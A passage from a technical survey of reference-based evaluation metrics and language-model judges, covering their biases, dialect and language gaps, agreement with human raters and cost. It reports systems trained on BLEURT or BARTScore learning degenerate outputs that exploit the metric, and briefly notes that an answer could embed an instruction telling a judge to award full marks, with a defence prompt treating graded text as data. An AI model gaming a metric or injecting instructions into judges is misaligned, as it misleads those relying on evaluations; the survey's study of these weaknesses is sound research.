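| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

NegBLEURT's figure for negation is six times BLEURT-20's, but the two are different models, and NegBLEURT's figure for an unrelated sentence is also twice as large. As a share of the unrelated-sentence figure, negation is 19% for BLEURT-20 and 57% for NegBLEURT, while altered numbers are about 6% for both. Shuffling words hardly changes NegBLEURT's score. In a separate test, NegBLEURT was as insensitive to swapped words as the tiny model it started from, so it would probably not detect that an answer had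 reversed who did what to whom.

The two MPNet columns use the same model, so comparing them shows the effect of the training. Sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and sensitivity to opposites also improved, although most of the training pairs contain simple negations. But sensitivity to numbers only moved from 0.01 to 0.02, and sensitivity to names fell from 0.12 to 0.04. The benefit did not carry over to numbers or names, so a metric for factual answers would also need training pairs with wrong numbers and names.

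## Scores that favour certain systems, groups or optimised texts

A metric is biased if it gives one kind of text higher scores than another and human judgements of quality do not explain the gap. Suppose raters give the answers of two systems the same average rating, but a metric gives them averages of 0.90 and 0.87. The metric then has a bias of 0.03 towards the first system. In general, for two kinds of text $A$ and $B$ with the same human rating $q$, the bias in the metric's score $m$ is

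$$b = \mathbb{E}[m \mid A, q] - \mathbb{E}[m \mid B, q].$$

A good correlation doesn't rule out such a bias, because a metric can rank the texts within each group well and still score one whole group too low.

### Copied sentences and related models

Yuan and colleagues tested their own metric, BARTScore, for bias by comparing its ranking of 24 summarisers with a ranking based on human ratings. Ten of the systems are *extractive* (they copy sentences from the article) and fourteen are *abstractive* (they write new ones). BARTScore ranked the abstractive systems much more accurately than the extractive ones. Yuan and colleagues expect this weakness to matter less as abstractive systems become dominant.

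The result shows that BARTScore is poor at ranking extractive systems against each other, but it doesn't show that BARTScore scores them too low as a group. These systems may also be closer together in quality, in which case small errors could reorder them. Question-answering systems that copy answers from a retrieved passage could cause a similar problem.

A metric might also favour texts written by its own underlying model. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, tested this with 20 metrics that score a text by its probability. Six were versions of BARTScore, seven of T5Score (the same idea with the T5 model) and six of GPTScore, and one used a model from Cohere. Models from the same families summarised 500 articles from each of two news datasets. Every metric then scored every model's summaries, once against the article and once against a human-written reference.

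Liu and colleagues found that scores tended to be higher when the metric and the summariser used the same model, especially if they also had the same size and fine-tuning. The effect was much stronger when the metric scored without a reference. The results are shown in heatmaps, with no average size reported for the effect. They rescaled each metric's scores so that the lowest-scoring summariser got 0 and the highest got 1, which makes a tiny raw lead look the same as a large one.

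Differences in quality are unlikely to explain this preference. On a smaller set with human ratings, experts gave BART's summaries an average of 4.57 out of 5 and T5's 4.52. Yet T5-based metrics tended to favour T5's summaries, while BART-based metrics favoured BART's.

Shared training can produce this effect even when the summaries are equally good. A model generates a summary by searching for a text $y$ that is probable given the article $s$. A metric that uses the same model without a reference then scores the summary by the same probability, $p(y \mid s)$. Suppose one model gives the pieces of summary A a typical probability of 0.6 and those of summary B 0.4, and another model does the reverse. The first model will write A and the second will write B. Used as metrics, each gives its own summary −0.51 (the natural log of 0.6) and the other's −0.92 (the natural log of 0.4). If the metric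 takes a reference as input instead of the article, it no longer computes the probability used to choose the summary, which probably explains why the effect is weaker.

The models' fine-tuning data can affect scores more than their family does. T5-based metrics fine-tuned on XSum's one-sentence summaries scored BART models fine-tuned on the same data above plain T5 models. Length also contributes to the bias, because most of the BARTScore and GPTScore versions gave longer summaries higher scores, and the BART models without summarisation training wrote some of the longest.

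Liu and colleagues suggest that self-preference may contribute to the metrics' low agreement with raters. This could be true of GPT-2, whose summaries had the lowest average human rating (3.57), but it doesn't explain BART's low agreement. Raters liked BART's summaries best, so a preference for them should have increased agreement. Yet BART-large fine-tuned on news summaries had a Spearman correlation of only 0.255 with ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.547 for the smallest T5.

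The study did not test BERTScore or BLEURT, whose underlying models do not write the answers. But both would probably favour a candidate if a related model had written the reference, since related models tend to word things alike. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes the same-family preference in newer language-model judges and suggests reserving one model family for evaluation. It also suggests letting several models vote and leaving out any related to the system under test.

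### Stereotypes in paired sentences

A metric can also treat groups of people differently. Sun, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *BERTScore is Unfair* with pairs of candidates that differ only in the words that identify a group. For the reference "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help", one candidate replaces the second "the nurse" with "she" and the other with "he". Nothing in the sentence indicates the nurse's gender, so a fair metric should give both candidates the same score. BERTScore gave 72.5 to "she" and 53.4 to "he", and BLEURT gave 96.8 and 87.5. These scores are rescaled so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 100, and the gaps are much smaller on the metrics' usual scales.

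The test covers six attributes: gender (396 pairs), race (179), socioeconomic status (130), religion (105), age (71) and physical appearance (62). For every attribute except gender, the researchers wrote neutral references by removing or replacing the identifying words. They defined bias as the average absolute gap between the scores of the two candidates:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat{S}_{i,1}-\hat{S}_{i,2}\right|.$$

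| Metric | Gender | Race | Socioeconomic status | Religion | Age | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.10 | 0.19 | 2.79 | 0.61 | 2.35 | 0.94 |
| METEOR | 1.08 | 2.79 | 5.46 | 4.08 | 6.03 | 3.41 |
| BERTScore, RoBERTa-large | 6.99 | 2.59 | 7.40 | 4.63 | 8.23 | 7.94 |
| BLEURT, BERT-large | 27.08 | 4.00 | 14.60 | 16.18 | 15.07 | 7.98 |
| BARTScore F score, BART-large | 9.47 | 1.67 | 3.47 | 4.70 | 3.83 | 6.38 |

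The learned metrics generally have larger gaps than the lexical ones, although METEOR's gap for race is larger than BERTScore's. BLEU is nearly neutral on gender because neither "he" nor "she" appears in the reference, which makes both equally wrong. In BERTScore or MoverScore, "she" can match "nurse" because the language model has learned to associate the two. When the researchers visualised MoverScore's matches for one sentence, "she" matched "nurse" and "he" matched "the".

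An absolute gap doesn't show which candidate scored higher, so it also includes random effects of changing a word. Sun, He and colleagues therefore report a second version for gender, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel. BERTScore's figure falls from 6.99 to 4.43, BARTScore's from 9.47 to 3.54 and BLEURT's from 27.08 to 7.92. BLEURT's scores change more than BERTScore's when the pronoun changes, but less consistently in one direction. If the remaining gaps favour the stereotype, about 65% of BLEURT's total gap goes in that direction, compared with 82% of BERTScore's.

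The researchers collected no human ratings of these pairs. This matters little for pronouns, since either one fits the reference equally well, but it matters more for some of the other attributes. In one sentence about a person short of money, the candidate says "apartment" and the neutral reference says "house". A rater might reasonably find one candidate closer in meaning to such a reference than the other, which would partly justify the gap in scores.

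BARTScore's gender gap depends heavily on the direction of scoring. With BART-large, the gap was 14.17 for the probability of the candidate given the reference and 3.69 for the probability of the reference given the candidate. Sun, He and colleagues recommend the second direction, which BARTScore's developers call recall. For short answers, however, recall can favour a wrong answer that nearly copies the reference.

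They also tested two ways of reducing the bias. One is to run BERTScore on a version of BERT-large whose training texts had gendered words swapped, so that the model saw "he" and "she" in the same contexts. This lowered the gender gap from 4.39 to 2.09 and barely changed agreement with translation raters. The other is to add small trainable layers, called *adapters*, to the existing model and leave the rest of it unchanged. For a neutral reference $r$, two candidates $c_1$ and $c_2$ that differ only in gendered words, and an ordinary sentence pair $(p,h)$, training minimises

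$$\left(M(c_1,r)-M(c_2,r)\right)^2 + \left(M(p,h)-M_{\text{old}}(p,h)\right)^2.$$

The first term pushes the two candidates' scores together, and the second keeps the metric $M$'s scores on other texts close to their old values. With about 800,000 training examples, adapters lowered the gender gap of a BERT-base version of BLEURT from 29.97 to 10.46, and its correlation with human ratings of translations rose from 0.766 to 0.807. BARTScore's gap fell from 3.67 to 2.35, but its agreement with raters also fell slightly. The team tried these remedies only for gender, so they may not work for the other attributes.

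### Dialects and languages with little training data

Lexical metrics look fair in the pronoun test, but not when groups use different words for the same thing. *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text* (Sun, Sellam and colleagues, 2023) compared rewrites in another dialect with edits that change the meaning. For example, if the reference has "as recently as April", the Indian English "recently only in April" should score higher than "as recently as May".

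For Portuguese and Mandarin, they used human translations of the same English sentences into two regional varieties. They created a version with the wrong meaning by altering the English sentence and translating it by machine. The table shows how often each metric, including the paraphrase-based PRISM and the embedding-based YiSi, scored the dialect version higher than the one with the wrong meaning.

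| Metric | English | Portuguese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 53% | 59% | 59% |
| PRISM | 51% | 53% | 47% |
| YiSi | 53% | 36% | 46% |
| chrF | 46% | 35% | 36% |
| BLEU | 49% | 35% | 35% |

BLEURT did best, but it scored the version with the wrong meaning higher in about 40% of Portuguese and Mandarin cases. No metric did significantly better than chance on English.

The Portuguese and Mandarin results probably overstate the effect of dialect. Two people translating the same sentence will choose different words even if they speak the same dialect, and this also lowers similarity scores. Sun, Sellam and colleagues checked that the metrics scored correct machine translations above altered ones, but an altered translation may differ from the correct one by only a word or phrase. Comparing two human translations in the same dialect would have been a better control. The English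 test isolates dialect better because both kinds of edit are small.

To fix this, they add a training stage in which the model learns to identify a sentence's regional variety. In a large model, this raised the success rate from 57% to 65% for Portuguese and from 51% to 59% for Mandarin. An even larger model reached 82% and 74% without the extra stage, and adding it brought no further improvement.

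*IrokoBench* (2024), a benchmark for African languages, used AfriCOMET, a version of COMET for those languages. The scores did not track human judgements for Lingala, Twi and Wolof, which are missing from the pretraining data of AfriCOMET's base model. An earlier study had found a Spearman correlation of just 0.060 for Twi.

The multilingual model that BERTScore typically uses covers Hausa but not Fongbe, a language of Benin. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the model's embeddings "collapse" for both languages, meaning they barely separate different texts. It gives a correlation between metrics and human judgement of 1.0 for Fongbe and 0.5 for Hausa, the opposite of what coverage would predict. These correlations may come from very few systems, since a Spearman correlation over three items can take only four values, including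 1.0 and 0.5.

Learned metrics work better for languages with little training data than for those with none. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared four learned metrics with native speakers' ratings of 315 translations per language. The average Spearman correlation was 0.289 for Bengali (the language with the least data), 0.239 for Thai and 0.094 for Chinese. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024) recommends reporting a learned and a lexical metric together. This is sensible, but agreement between the two does not prove that the scores are right, since both can penalise an unfamiliar dialect.

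### Training a translation system to raise its score

The biases described so far appear in texts that were not optimised for the metric. A system trained on a metric's scores can learn to produce texts that score well for reasons other than quality. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* by training translation systems to raise one metric at a time.

They first trained each system in the ordinary way, on human translations. They then used *minimum risk training*. For each source sentence, the system proposes 12 translations, the metric compares each with the reference, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Formally, it minimises

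$$R(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{\hat{y}\in Y(x)} P(\hat{y}\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y},y),$$

where $Y(x)$ is the set of proposed translations of $x$, and $\Delta$ is a loss that is low when the metric's score is high. The table shows how all the metrics had changed for English-to-German translation when the metric used for training reached its peak. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

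| Metric used for training | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | −0.2% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | +92% | −80% | −574% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | −20% | +15% | −435% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | −1% | +2% | +13% |

After training on BLEURT, the system translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff, and another 386 as a nearly identical one. BLEURT-20 scores this review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a *universal translation* because it scores well whatever the reference is, and it would pass almost any threshold if it were given as an answer to a question.

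Training on BARTScore led to a different kind of nonsense. The most common output for German to English was "Mallorca!" repeated many times, which fits the earlier finding that repeating a phrase raises BARTScore. When the team used only the probability of the reference given the candidate, the system learned suffixes that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the English-German training texts, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable." The translation system could therefore produce such sentences easily, and BLEURT gave them high scores. The researchers suspect that BLEURT's training data have a similar imbalance, but they did not test this by retraining BLEURT.

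The BLEURT failure was severe for translation into German and Chinese, but translation into English stayed stable, and its COMET scores improved. The study therefore doesn't show that a universal English answer exists for BLEURT. Optimising for BARTScore lowered scores on the other metrics in all six translation directions tested.

Training a system to optimise BERTScore raised its BERTScore by only 0.7%, which may partly explain why the metric looks the most robust.

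Training on BLEURT together with BERTScore or COMET prevented the collapse, because a text then had to score well on both metrics. Keeping some of the ordinary training on human translations also prevented it, and worked best at 40% to 60% of the total loss. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55, the maximum for 3,003 different sentences. Training on BLEURT alone reduced it to 6.58, equivalent to using about 96 sentences equally often. Training on either pair of metrics brought it back to 11.55.

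### Similarity as a reward for open-ended answers

Language models usually learn to give better answers from a *reward model*, which predicts human preferences and needs many human comparisons for its own training. A similarity metric needs only one good answer per question. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reference Answers*, used BERTScore this way in a method called RefAlign. The model writes two answers to each prompt, BERTScore compares both with the reference, and training makes the higher-scoring answer more probable and the other less so. The reward is BERTScore's recall with a small bonus for short answers:

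$$R(y,y^{*}) = \left(1+\frac{1}{C+|y|}\right)R_{\text{BERT}}(y,y^{*}).$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length and $C$ is a constant, set to 40 in the main experiment, where a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the references. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to a fixed set of answers, after a correction for length. SimPO, the strongest of the earlier methods, trained on pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked.

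| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 17.1% | 26.0% |
| Imitating the references | 21.0% | 32.5% |
| BERTScore as reward | 31.5% | 38.9% |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 44.7% |

The BERTScore reward worked clearly better than imitating the same references, and it nearly matched SimPO for Mistral. But SimPO did not have the references from the 70-billion-parameter model, so some of the gain may come from the better teacher. Answers also grew longer, by 57% for Mistral and 23% for Llama, as one would expect from a reward based on recall.

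The quality of the references mattered a great deal. In a safety test with 83 harmful requests, the trained model gave less harmful answers than an established safety-trained model in 48% of cases when Llama had written the references, but in only 14% when the references came from the original dataset.

The most relevant result for factual answers comes from a test in which GPT-4 marked answers to 500 Natural Questions against the references. RefAlign raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 34.8% to 47.4%, while a rival method that started from the same fine-tuning data but used a reward model reached 35.0%. Two of the other three models gained less than three points over their original versions. One wrong word barely lowers the BERTScore of a long answer, so a model can often gain more by copying the reference's style than by getting a decisive fact right.

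All these results rely on GPT-4 models as judges. *BLEUBERI* (2025) also used human evaluators. It trained three base models on general instructions with a much cruder reward, BLEU. On four benchmarks, these models matched and sometimes exceeded models trained with a reward model, and the human evaluators found their outputs just as good. If counting shared word sequences is enough, the success of RefAlign may owe more to the good references than to BERTScore's embeddings. Such references are now cheap to generate. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which compares several rewards including ROUGE and BERTScore, paid about $40 for 60,000 reference answers from DeepSeek.

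*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) treats ROUGE and BERTScore as baselines to beat, because such metrics correlate poorly with human preferences on long answers. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore's F1, limited to between 0 and 1, as its reward for the meaning of an open-ended answer. Empty answers receive 0.

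### When a higher score stops meaning a better text

It may seem odd that a metric with a weak correlation can be a useful reward. A simple case of optimisation is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. If quality and score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the chosen answer's expected quality is above average by

$$\rho\,k_n\,\sigma_q,$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the spread of quality and $k_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal values. For 16 answers, $k_n$ is about 1.77. A perfect metric would gain 1.77 standard deviations in quality, and one with a correlation of 0.4 would still gain 0.71.

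Zhao, Xu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 600 prompts. GPT-4o, rather than human raters, compared the answer that BERTScore chose with the one that a reward model chose. For answers by the model Zephyr-7B, BERTScore's choice won 23.8% of the comparisons, tied 49.0% and lost 27.2%. The researchers stress that BERTScore's choice won or tied in about 70% of cases, but the reward model's choice did so slightly more often, in 76%.

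When there is no reference to compare with, a system can use *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which chooses the candidate that is most similar on average to the system's other candidates. Yan and colleagues cite a case study that used this method to show that COMET is insensitive to numbers and names.

The formula fails when the metric greatly overrates a few texts. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a universal text that scores 0.87 whatever the reference. A validation set of 5,000 ordinary outputs has a 61% chance of containing none, and a single one would hardly change the correlation. A training run that generates a million outputs would produce about 100 of them, and each would make the model more likely to generate such texts. The metric's published correlation could therefore be accurate without revealing the problem.

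Training on a metric can help at first and do harm later. Before the English-to-German system collapsed, training on BLEURT had also raised its COMET scores, although BLEU and BERTScore fell. Optimisation is useful as long as independent judgements of quality rise with the score. If the score keeps rising after they stop, the system is exploiting the metric. Finding that point requires new human ratings of the optimised system's outputs during training. Checking the outputs with other metrics is cheaper and would have exposed the hotel reviews at once, but Yan and colleagues point out that comparing metrics cannot reveal a flaw they all share.

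## Comparison with language-model judges

*TruthfulQA*, a benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), includes an early comparison between BLEURT and a language-model judge. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. Each question has several true and several false reference answers.

The false references allow a different use of similarity. Let $T$ be the true references for a question, $F$ the false ones, and $B(r,a)$ the BLEURT score of answer $a$ against reference $r$. The answer's score is

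$$s(a) = \max_{r\in T}B(r,a) - \max_{r\in F}B(r,a),$$

and the answer counts as truthful if $s$ is positive. An answer that scores 0.62 against the closest true reference and 0.55 against the closest false one gets 0.07 and passes.

Zero is a natural threshold for this method, and anything that raises or lowers both similarities equally, such as an unusual style, cancels out. But a true and a false reference can differ by little more than a "not", and BLEURT reacts weakly to negation. The method can also fail when an answer contains a falsehood missing from the false references, because the closest reference may then be a true one.

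GPT-judge was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters that Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned to predict whether an answer is true. It received the question and the answer but no reference. It matched human labels on 90% to 96% of answers, depending on which models wrote them, and did better than BLEURT and ROUGE-1. GPT-judge had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the benchmark's own references and on other models' labelled answers to the same questions. Its developers did not need it to work on new questions.

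### How a judge grades against a reference

Most judges today are general models with no special training for grading. The prompt contains the question, the reference, the candidate and some instructions, and the model generates a verdict. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version for questions about long logs of AI agents at work. Its judge, the open model Qwen3-32B, has to check whether the candidate is factually correct compared with the reference, complete, and relevant to the question, and then reply "yes" or "no".

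*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate procedure from the RAGAS software library. The judge scores the candidate 0, 2 or 4 on each of two prompts, which present the reference and the candidate in different orders. The library divides both scores by 4 and averages them, so a 4 and a 2 give 0.75. Changing the order reduces the effect of any preference the judge has for a text in a particular position.

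A judge that sees the question can recognise that "Four" fully answers how many steps a hypothesis test involves, and that a longer answer containing "seven" is wrong. Instructions can also set rules that no similarity score could follow. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) tell a judge to grade school mathematics like a strict teacher, giving 0.75 for the right method with a small arithmetic mistake and 0.5 for a solution that is right only up to the halfway point.

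Broader knowledge helps a judge recognise that "Walter Padick" and "Randall Flagg" are the same character, but it can also make the judge depart from the reference. In EVOUNA, human raters followed the references even where another answer was reasonable, so a judge that accepted such answers would agree with the raters less often. Prompts therefore need to specify whether the reference or the judge's own knowledge takes priority.

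Oliva and colleagues class BARTScore and GPTScore as judges too, since both use generative models, but neither metric generates a verdict.

### Greek examinations

Kyriazi and colleagues gave four models questions from two sets of Greek exams, the entrance tests for selective schools and the national university entrance exams. They used BERTScore and a judge model, Gemma-3-27B, to score the answers to 221 open-ended questions from the school tests and 891 from the university exams. The table shows average scores as percentages.

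| Model | School exams, BERTScore | School exams, judge | University exams, BERTScore | University exams, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.3 | 84.2 | 63.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.4 | 83.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| KriKri-8B | 68.3 | 69.9 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 45.5 | 65.7 | 30.8 |

BERTScore's averages range from 64% to 71%, and the language-model judge's from 31% to 84%. Kyriazi and colleagues conclude that BERTScore overstates Llama's performance and understates Gemma's. This conclusion compares the percentages directly even though they are on different scales, and baseline rescaling alone would change every BERTScore figure.

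The ranking of the models is more informative. On the school exams, BERTScore ranks the four models in the same order as the judge, even though its scores fall in a narrow range. On the university exams, it agrees with the judge on the order of only two of the six pairs of models and ranks the judge's top model last.

This reversal comes from Latin, Ancient Greek and biology, where Qwen's BERTScore is far below Llama's. These deficits put Qwen behind overall, even though it scores higher in six of the ten university subjects, including mathematics. In Latin, Qwen's BERTScore is 53.3 and Llama's is 62.1, while the judge gives them 66.1 and 32.7. The style or length of Qwen's answers in the three subjects may be responsible, though the study did not test this.

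A wrong answer can still be similar to its reference, as one mathematics problem shows. Orpheus and Hypatia have 27 sweets between them. Orpheus gives Hypatia some of his, which doubles her total and leaves him with three more than she has. The question asks how many each had at first. The correct answer is 21 for Orpheus and 6 for Hypatia, but Llama answered 15 and 12, the numbers after the gift. The judge gave this answer 0, while its BERTScore was about 0.70. The reference is a worked solution that includes 15 and 12, which probably raised the similarity.

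The judge's explanation that 15 and 12 satisfy none of the conditions is wrong, however, because they add up to 27 and differ by three, as they should after the gift. The judge could also be lenient. It gave 0.25 to an answer that misidentified what an Ancient Greek pronoun referred to, for showing some understanding of the passage. That answer came from Gemma-4, a model related to the judge, so bias towards related models may have contributed to the score.

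### Agreement with a judge is not agreement with people

In *What Comes Next?*, Hyeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how closely BERTScore follows judges' scores on a benchmark of children's picture books. Each system received one page and a description of what should happen next, then generated an illustration, narration and a line of speech for the next page. BERTScore compared the narration with the original book's. Three judges, who also had the original text, scored the narration from 1 to 10 on four qualities, including continuity with the current page and consistency with the original.

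Across 32 system configurations, the average BERTScore and the average judge score had a Pearson correlation of 0.538 and a Spearman correlation of 0.704. On a common scale of 0 to 10, BERTScore ranged from 8.02 to 9.08 and judge scores from 3.30 to 9.39. The correlations are less certain than they would be with 32 different narration models, because only 13 models wrote the narrations and the configurations otherwise differed only in their image and speech generators.

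Length explains part of the disagreement. The original narrations averaged 107 characters, while the large models wrote more than 200. The judges gave these longer texts high scores, but BERTScore rose only modestly. In Xian and colleagues' study of long answers, BERTScore fell as answers grew longer. Hyeon and colleagues consider the added detail unsuitable for picture books. If they are right, BERTScore is a better guide than the judges to the value of that detail.

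Settling such disagreements requires human ratings. Twenty-four annotators rated outputs for ten page transitions. Their average ratings of the narrations had a Spearman correlation of 0.863 with the judges' scores for the whole benchmark, and 0.784 when Hyeon and colleagues used the judges' scores for the same ten transitions.

Even a correlation of 0.863 between judges and people says little about how well BERTScore agrees with people. If $r_{BJ}$ is the correlation between BERTScore and the judges, and $r_{JH}$ the correlation between the judges and the human raters, then the correlation between BERTScore and the human raters must lie between

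$$r_{BJ}r_{JH} - \sqrt{(1-r_{BJ}^2)(1-r_{JH}^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad r_{BJ}r_{JH} + \sqrt{(1-r_{BJ}^2)(1-r_{JH}^2)}.$$

With correlations of 0.704 and 0.863, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.97, so it could agree with people poorly or even better than the judges do. The same problem affects the Greek results, which are compared only with the judge's scores.

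### How well judges agree with people

Zhao and colleagues checked their judge on 300 answers by GPT-5.2, each labelled by at least two people.

| Judge's verdict | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 190 | 7 |
| Incorrect | 15 | 88 |

The judge agreed with the human labels on 278 answers, or 92.7%, whereas accepting every answer would have matched them 68.3% of the time. The judge accepted 7% of the wrong answers. In EVOUNA, which used different questions, BERTScore accepted just over half. The wrong answers the judge accepted partly offset the correct ones it rejected, so its estimate of GPT-5.2's accuracy on the sample was 65.7%, close to the 68.3% from the human labels.

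*Judge's Verdict* is a much larger test. Han and colleagues had three annotators score each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference. The questions came from six datasets covering reading comprehension, conversation, technical support and company documents. Fifty-four language models then graded the same answers using the RAGAS procedure.

Pairs of human annotators had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801. The best judge, Mixtral-8x22B, averaged 0.813 with the three annotators, and Gemma-3-27B, the judge in the Greek study, averaged 0.812. The lowest score was only 0.005, from a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. Gemma's score supports the choice of it for comparing answers with references, though not specifically for Greek or for examination rubrics.

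A judge whose kappa with human annotators matches the kappa between annotators is about as reliable as one annotator. A judge with a higher kappa can still be wrong, because annotators make mistakes too.

Han and colleagues use kappa as well as correlation because a judge that grades too harshly can still correlate highly with human raters. They found that Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-4 Maverick had almost the same correlation with human raters (0.800 and 0.802), but Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller model, had a higher kappa (0.730 versus 0.712).

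Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, got far less favourable results with two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models scored 300 answers to questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions, and nine people scored the same answers from 0 to 100. The Pearson correlation with the average human score was 0.275 for Llama-3-8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both models scored the answers too high, by an average of 23 points for Llama-3-8B and 10 for Qwen2.5-7B.

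Small size alone cannot explain these results, because Han and colleagues tested the same two models:

| Judge | Correlation in *Judge's Verdict* | Correlation in Tiwari's study |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.778 | 0.275 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.670 | 0.340 |

Tiwari's judges had no reference answers, so they had to solve a mathematics problem themselves to grade an answer, whereas a judge with a reference mainly has to compare two answers. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model with 124 million parameters. If most of them were poor, judges had less variation in quality to detect. The human raters agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between their scores, so disagreement among them does not explain the low correlations.

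The choice of judge still matters when there is a reference. In *Judge's Verdict*, Qwen3-4B had a higher kappa than GPT-4o (0.749 and 0.728), and Llama-3.1-70B scored slightly higher than Llama-3.1-405B (0.798 and 0.790). These are all older models, and the ranking shows that one judge's results should not be assumed to carry over to a newer or larger model. Testing the judge on a small sample of human-labelled answers from the task at hand is a better guide.

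### Cost and reproducibility

BERTScore takes much less computation than most judges. One graphics card running at the speed Zhang and colleagues reported could score the roughly 28,000 narrations in the picture-book benchmark in under three minutes. The three text judges had to generate more than 84,000 replies, each with four scores and short explanations.

A judge that replies with one word needs less computation, but it still has to process the question and instructions. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so Qwen3-32B needs about 90 times as much computation per token as RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters.

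A judge's extra computation may not matter for an ordinary benchmark. Kyriazi and colleagues estimate that all their evaluation runs, including the judging, took about 24 GPU-hours. It matters more when scores serve as rewards during training. BERTScore could score a million outputs in about an hour and a half on one GPU, and a large judge would need far more computing power to match that speed.

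BERTScore also gives practically the same result every time if the model, settings and software stay the same. Language-model judges can be almost as consistent. When Tiwari ran each judge three times on every answer, Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers and Qwen for 92.3%. Llama agreed less with people than Qwen did, however, so repeatability is not evidence of accuracy.

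Hyeon and colleagues made their judges always choose the most probable next token, but warn that results may still differ between machines. Judges can also return malformed replies, which the team repaired with another language model. They excluded seven speech evaluations because the repair had added scores missing from the original reply.

### Changing versions and manipulation

A company can withdraw a judge that runs on its servers. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 model behind GPT-judge in early 2024, and researchers who wanted to keep using *TruthfulQA*'s original method had to train a replacement. Anyone can download and keep the models behind BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore, and the same is true of open judges such as Qwen3-32B.

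Replacing one judge with another can change the results noticeably. Among OpenAI's models, Han and colleagues found a kappa of 0.806 for GPT-4.5, 0.792 for GPT-4.1, 0.728 for GPT-4o and 0.720 for the chat version of GPT-5. Three successive versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 0.811, 0.798 and 0.786. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-32B's verdicts matched GPT-5.4's on 92.8% of answers but DeepSeek-v3.2's on only 84.7%. A change of that size could easily hide a real improvement of one system over another, or be mistaken for one, so scores from different judges should not appear in one ranking.

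Judges are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Oliva and colleagues cite evidence that asking a judge for reasons makes its ratings agree better with people's. They also warn that judges may rate factually wrong answers more highly for their length and polished language. A system trained on such a judge's ratings could raise its score by writing longer answers.

Because a judge follows instructions, an answer could include an instruction to award full marks. Hyeon and colleagues use prompts that instruct the judges to treat everything they grade as data, not as instructions. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge will ignore such an instruction.

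The three similarity metrics do not follow instructions, so this attack would not work on them, but they have other weaknesses. For example, BLEURT gives the hotel review a high score against almost any German reference. A language-model judge that is given the question should easily reject such a text. A fixed metric that needs little compute also lets a system try millions of outputs until it finds one that scores well. The same search would take much more compute with a large judge.

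### BERTScore in current research

Recent studies often report BERTScore alongside scores from a language-model judge. Kyriazi and colleagues use it as one of two scores for open-ended answers. The picture-book benchmark takes an unweighted average of seven scores, made up of BERTScore, four judge scores, and measures of the images and speech.

The equal weights in that average are misleading because BERTScore has little influence on the ranking. It varies by only 1.06 points between the best and worst configurations, so it can change the average by at most 0.15. The judges' text score varies by 6.09 points and can change the average by 0.87. Subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before averaging would give the two scores comparable influence.

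Hyeon and colleagues report that they used the English setting, F1 and no baseline rescaling. Readers can repeat the calculation with these kinds of details, which many papers omit.

BERTScore remains defensible for comparing new results with older ones, provided that the model, settings and references are the same. It is also useful for monitoring a system during development. If the average score on a fixed set of questions suddenly drops, reading some of the answers can show whether they have become worse or only different. In translation, where the reference largely determines what a good output should say, BERTScore is still a reasonable choice for comparing whole systems, although it may do no better than BLEU.

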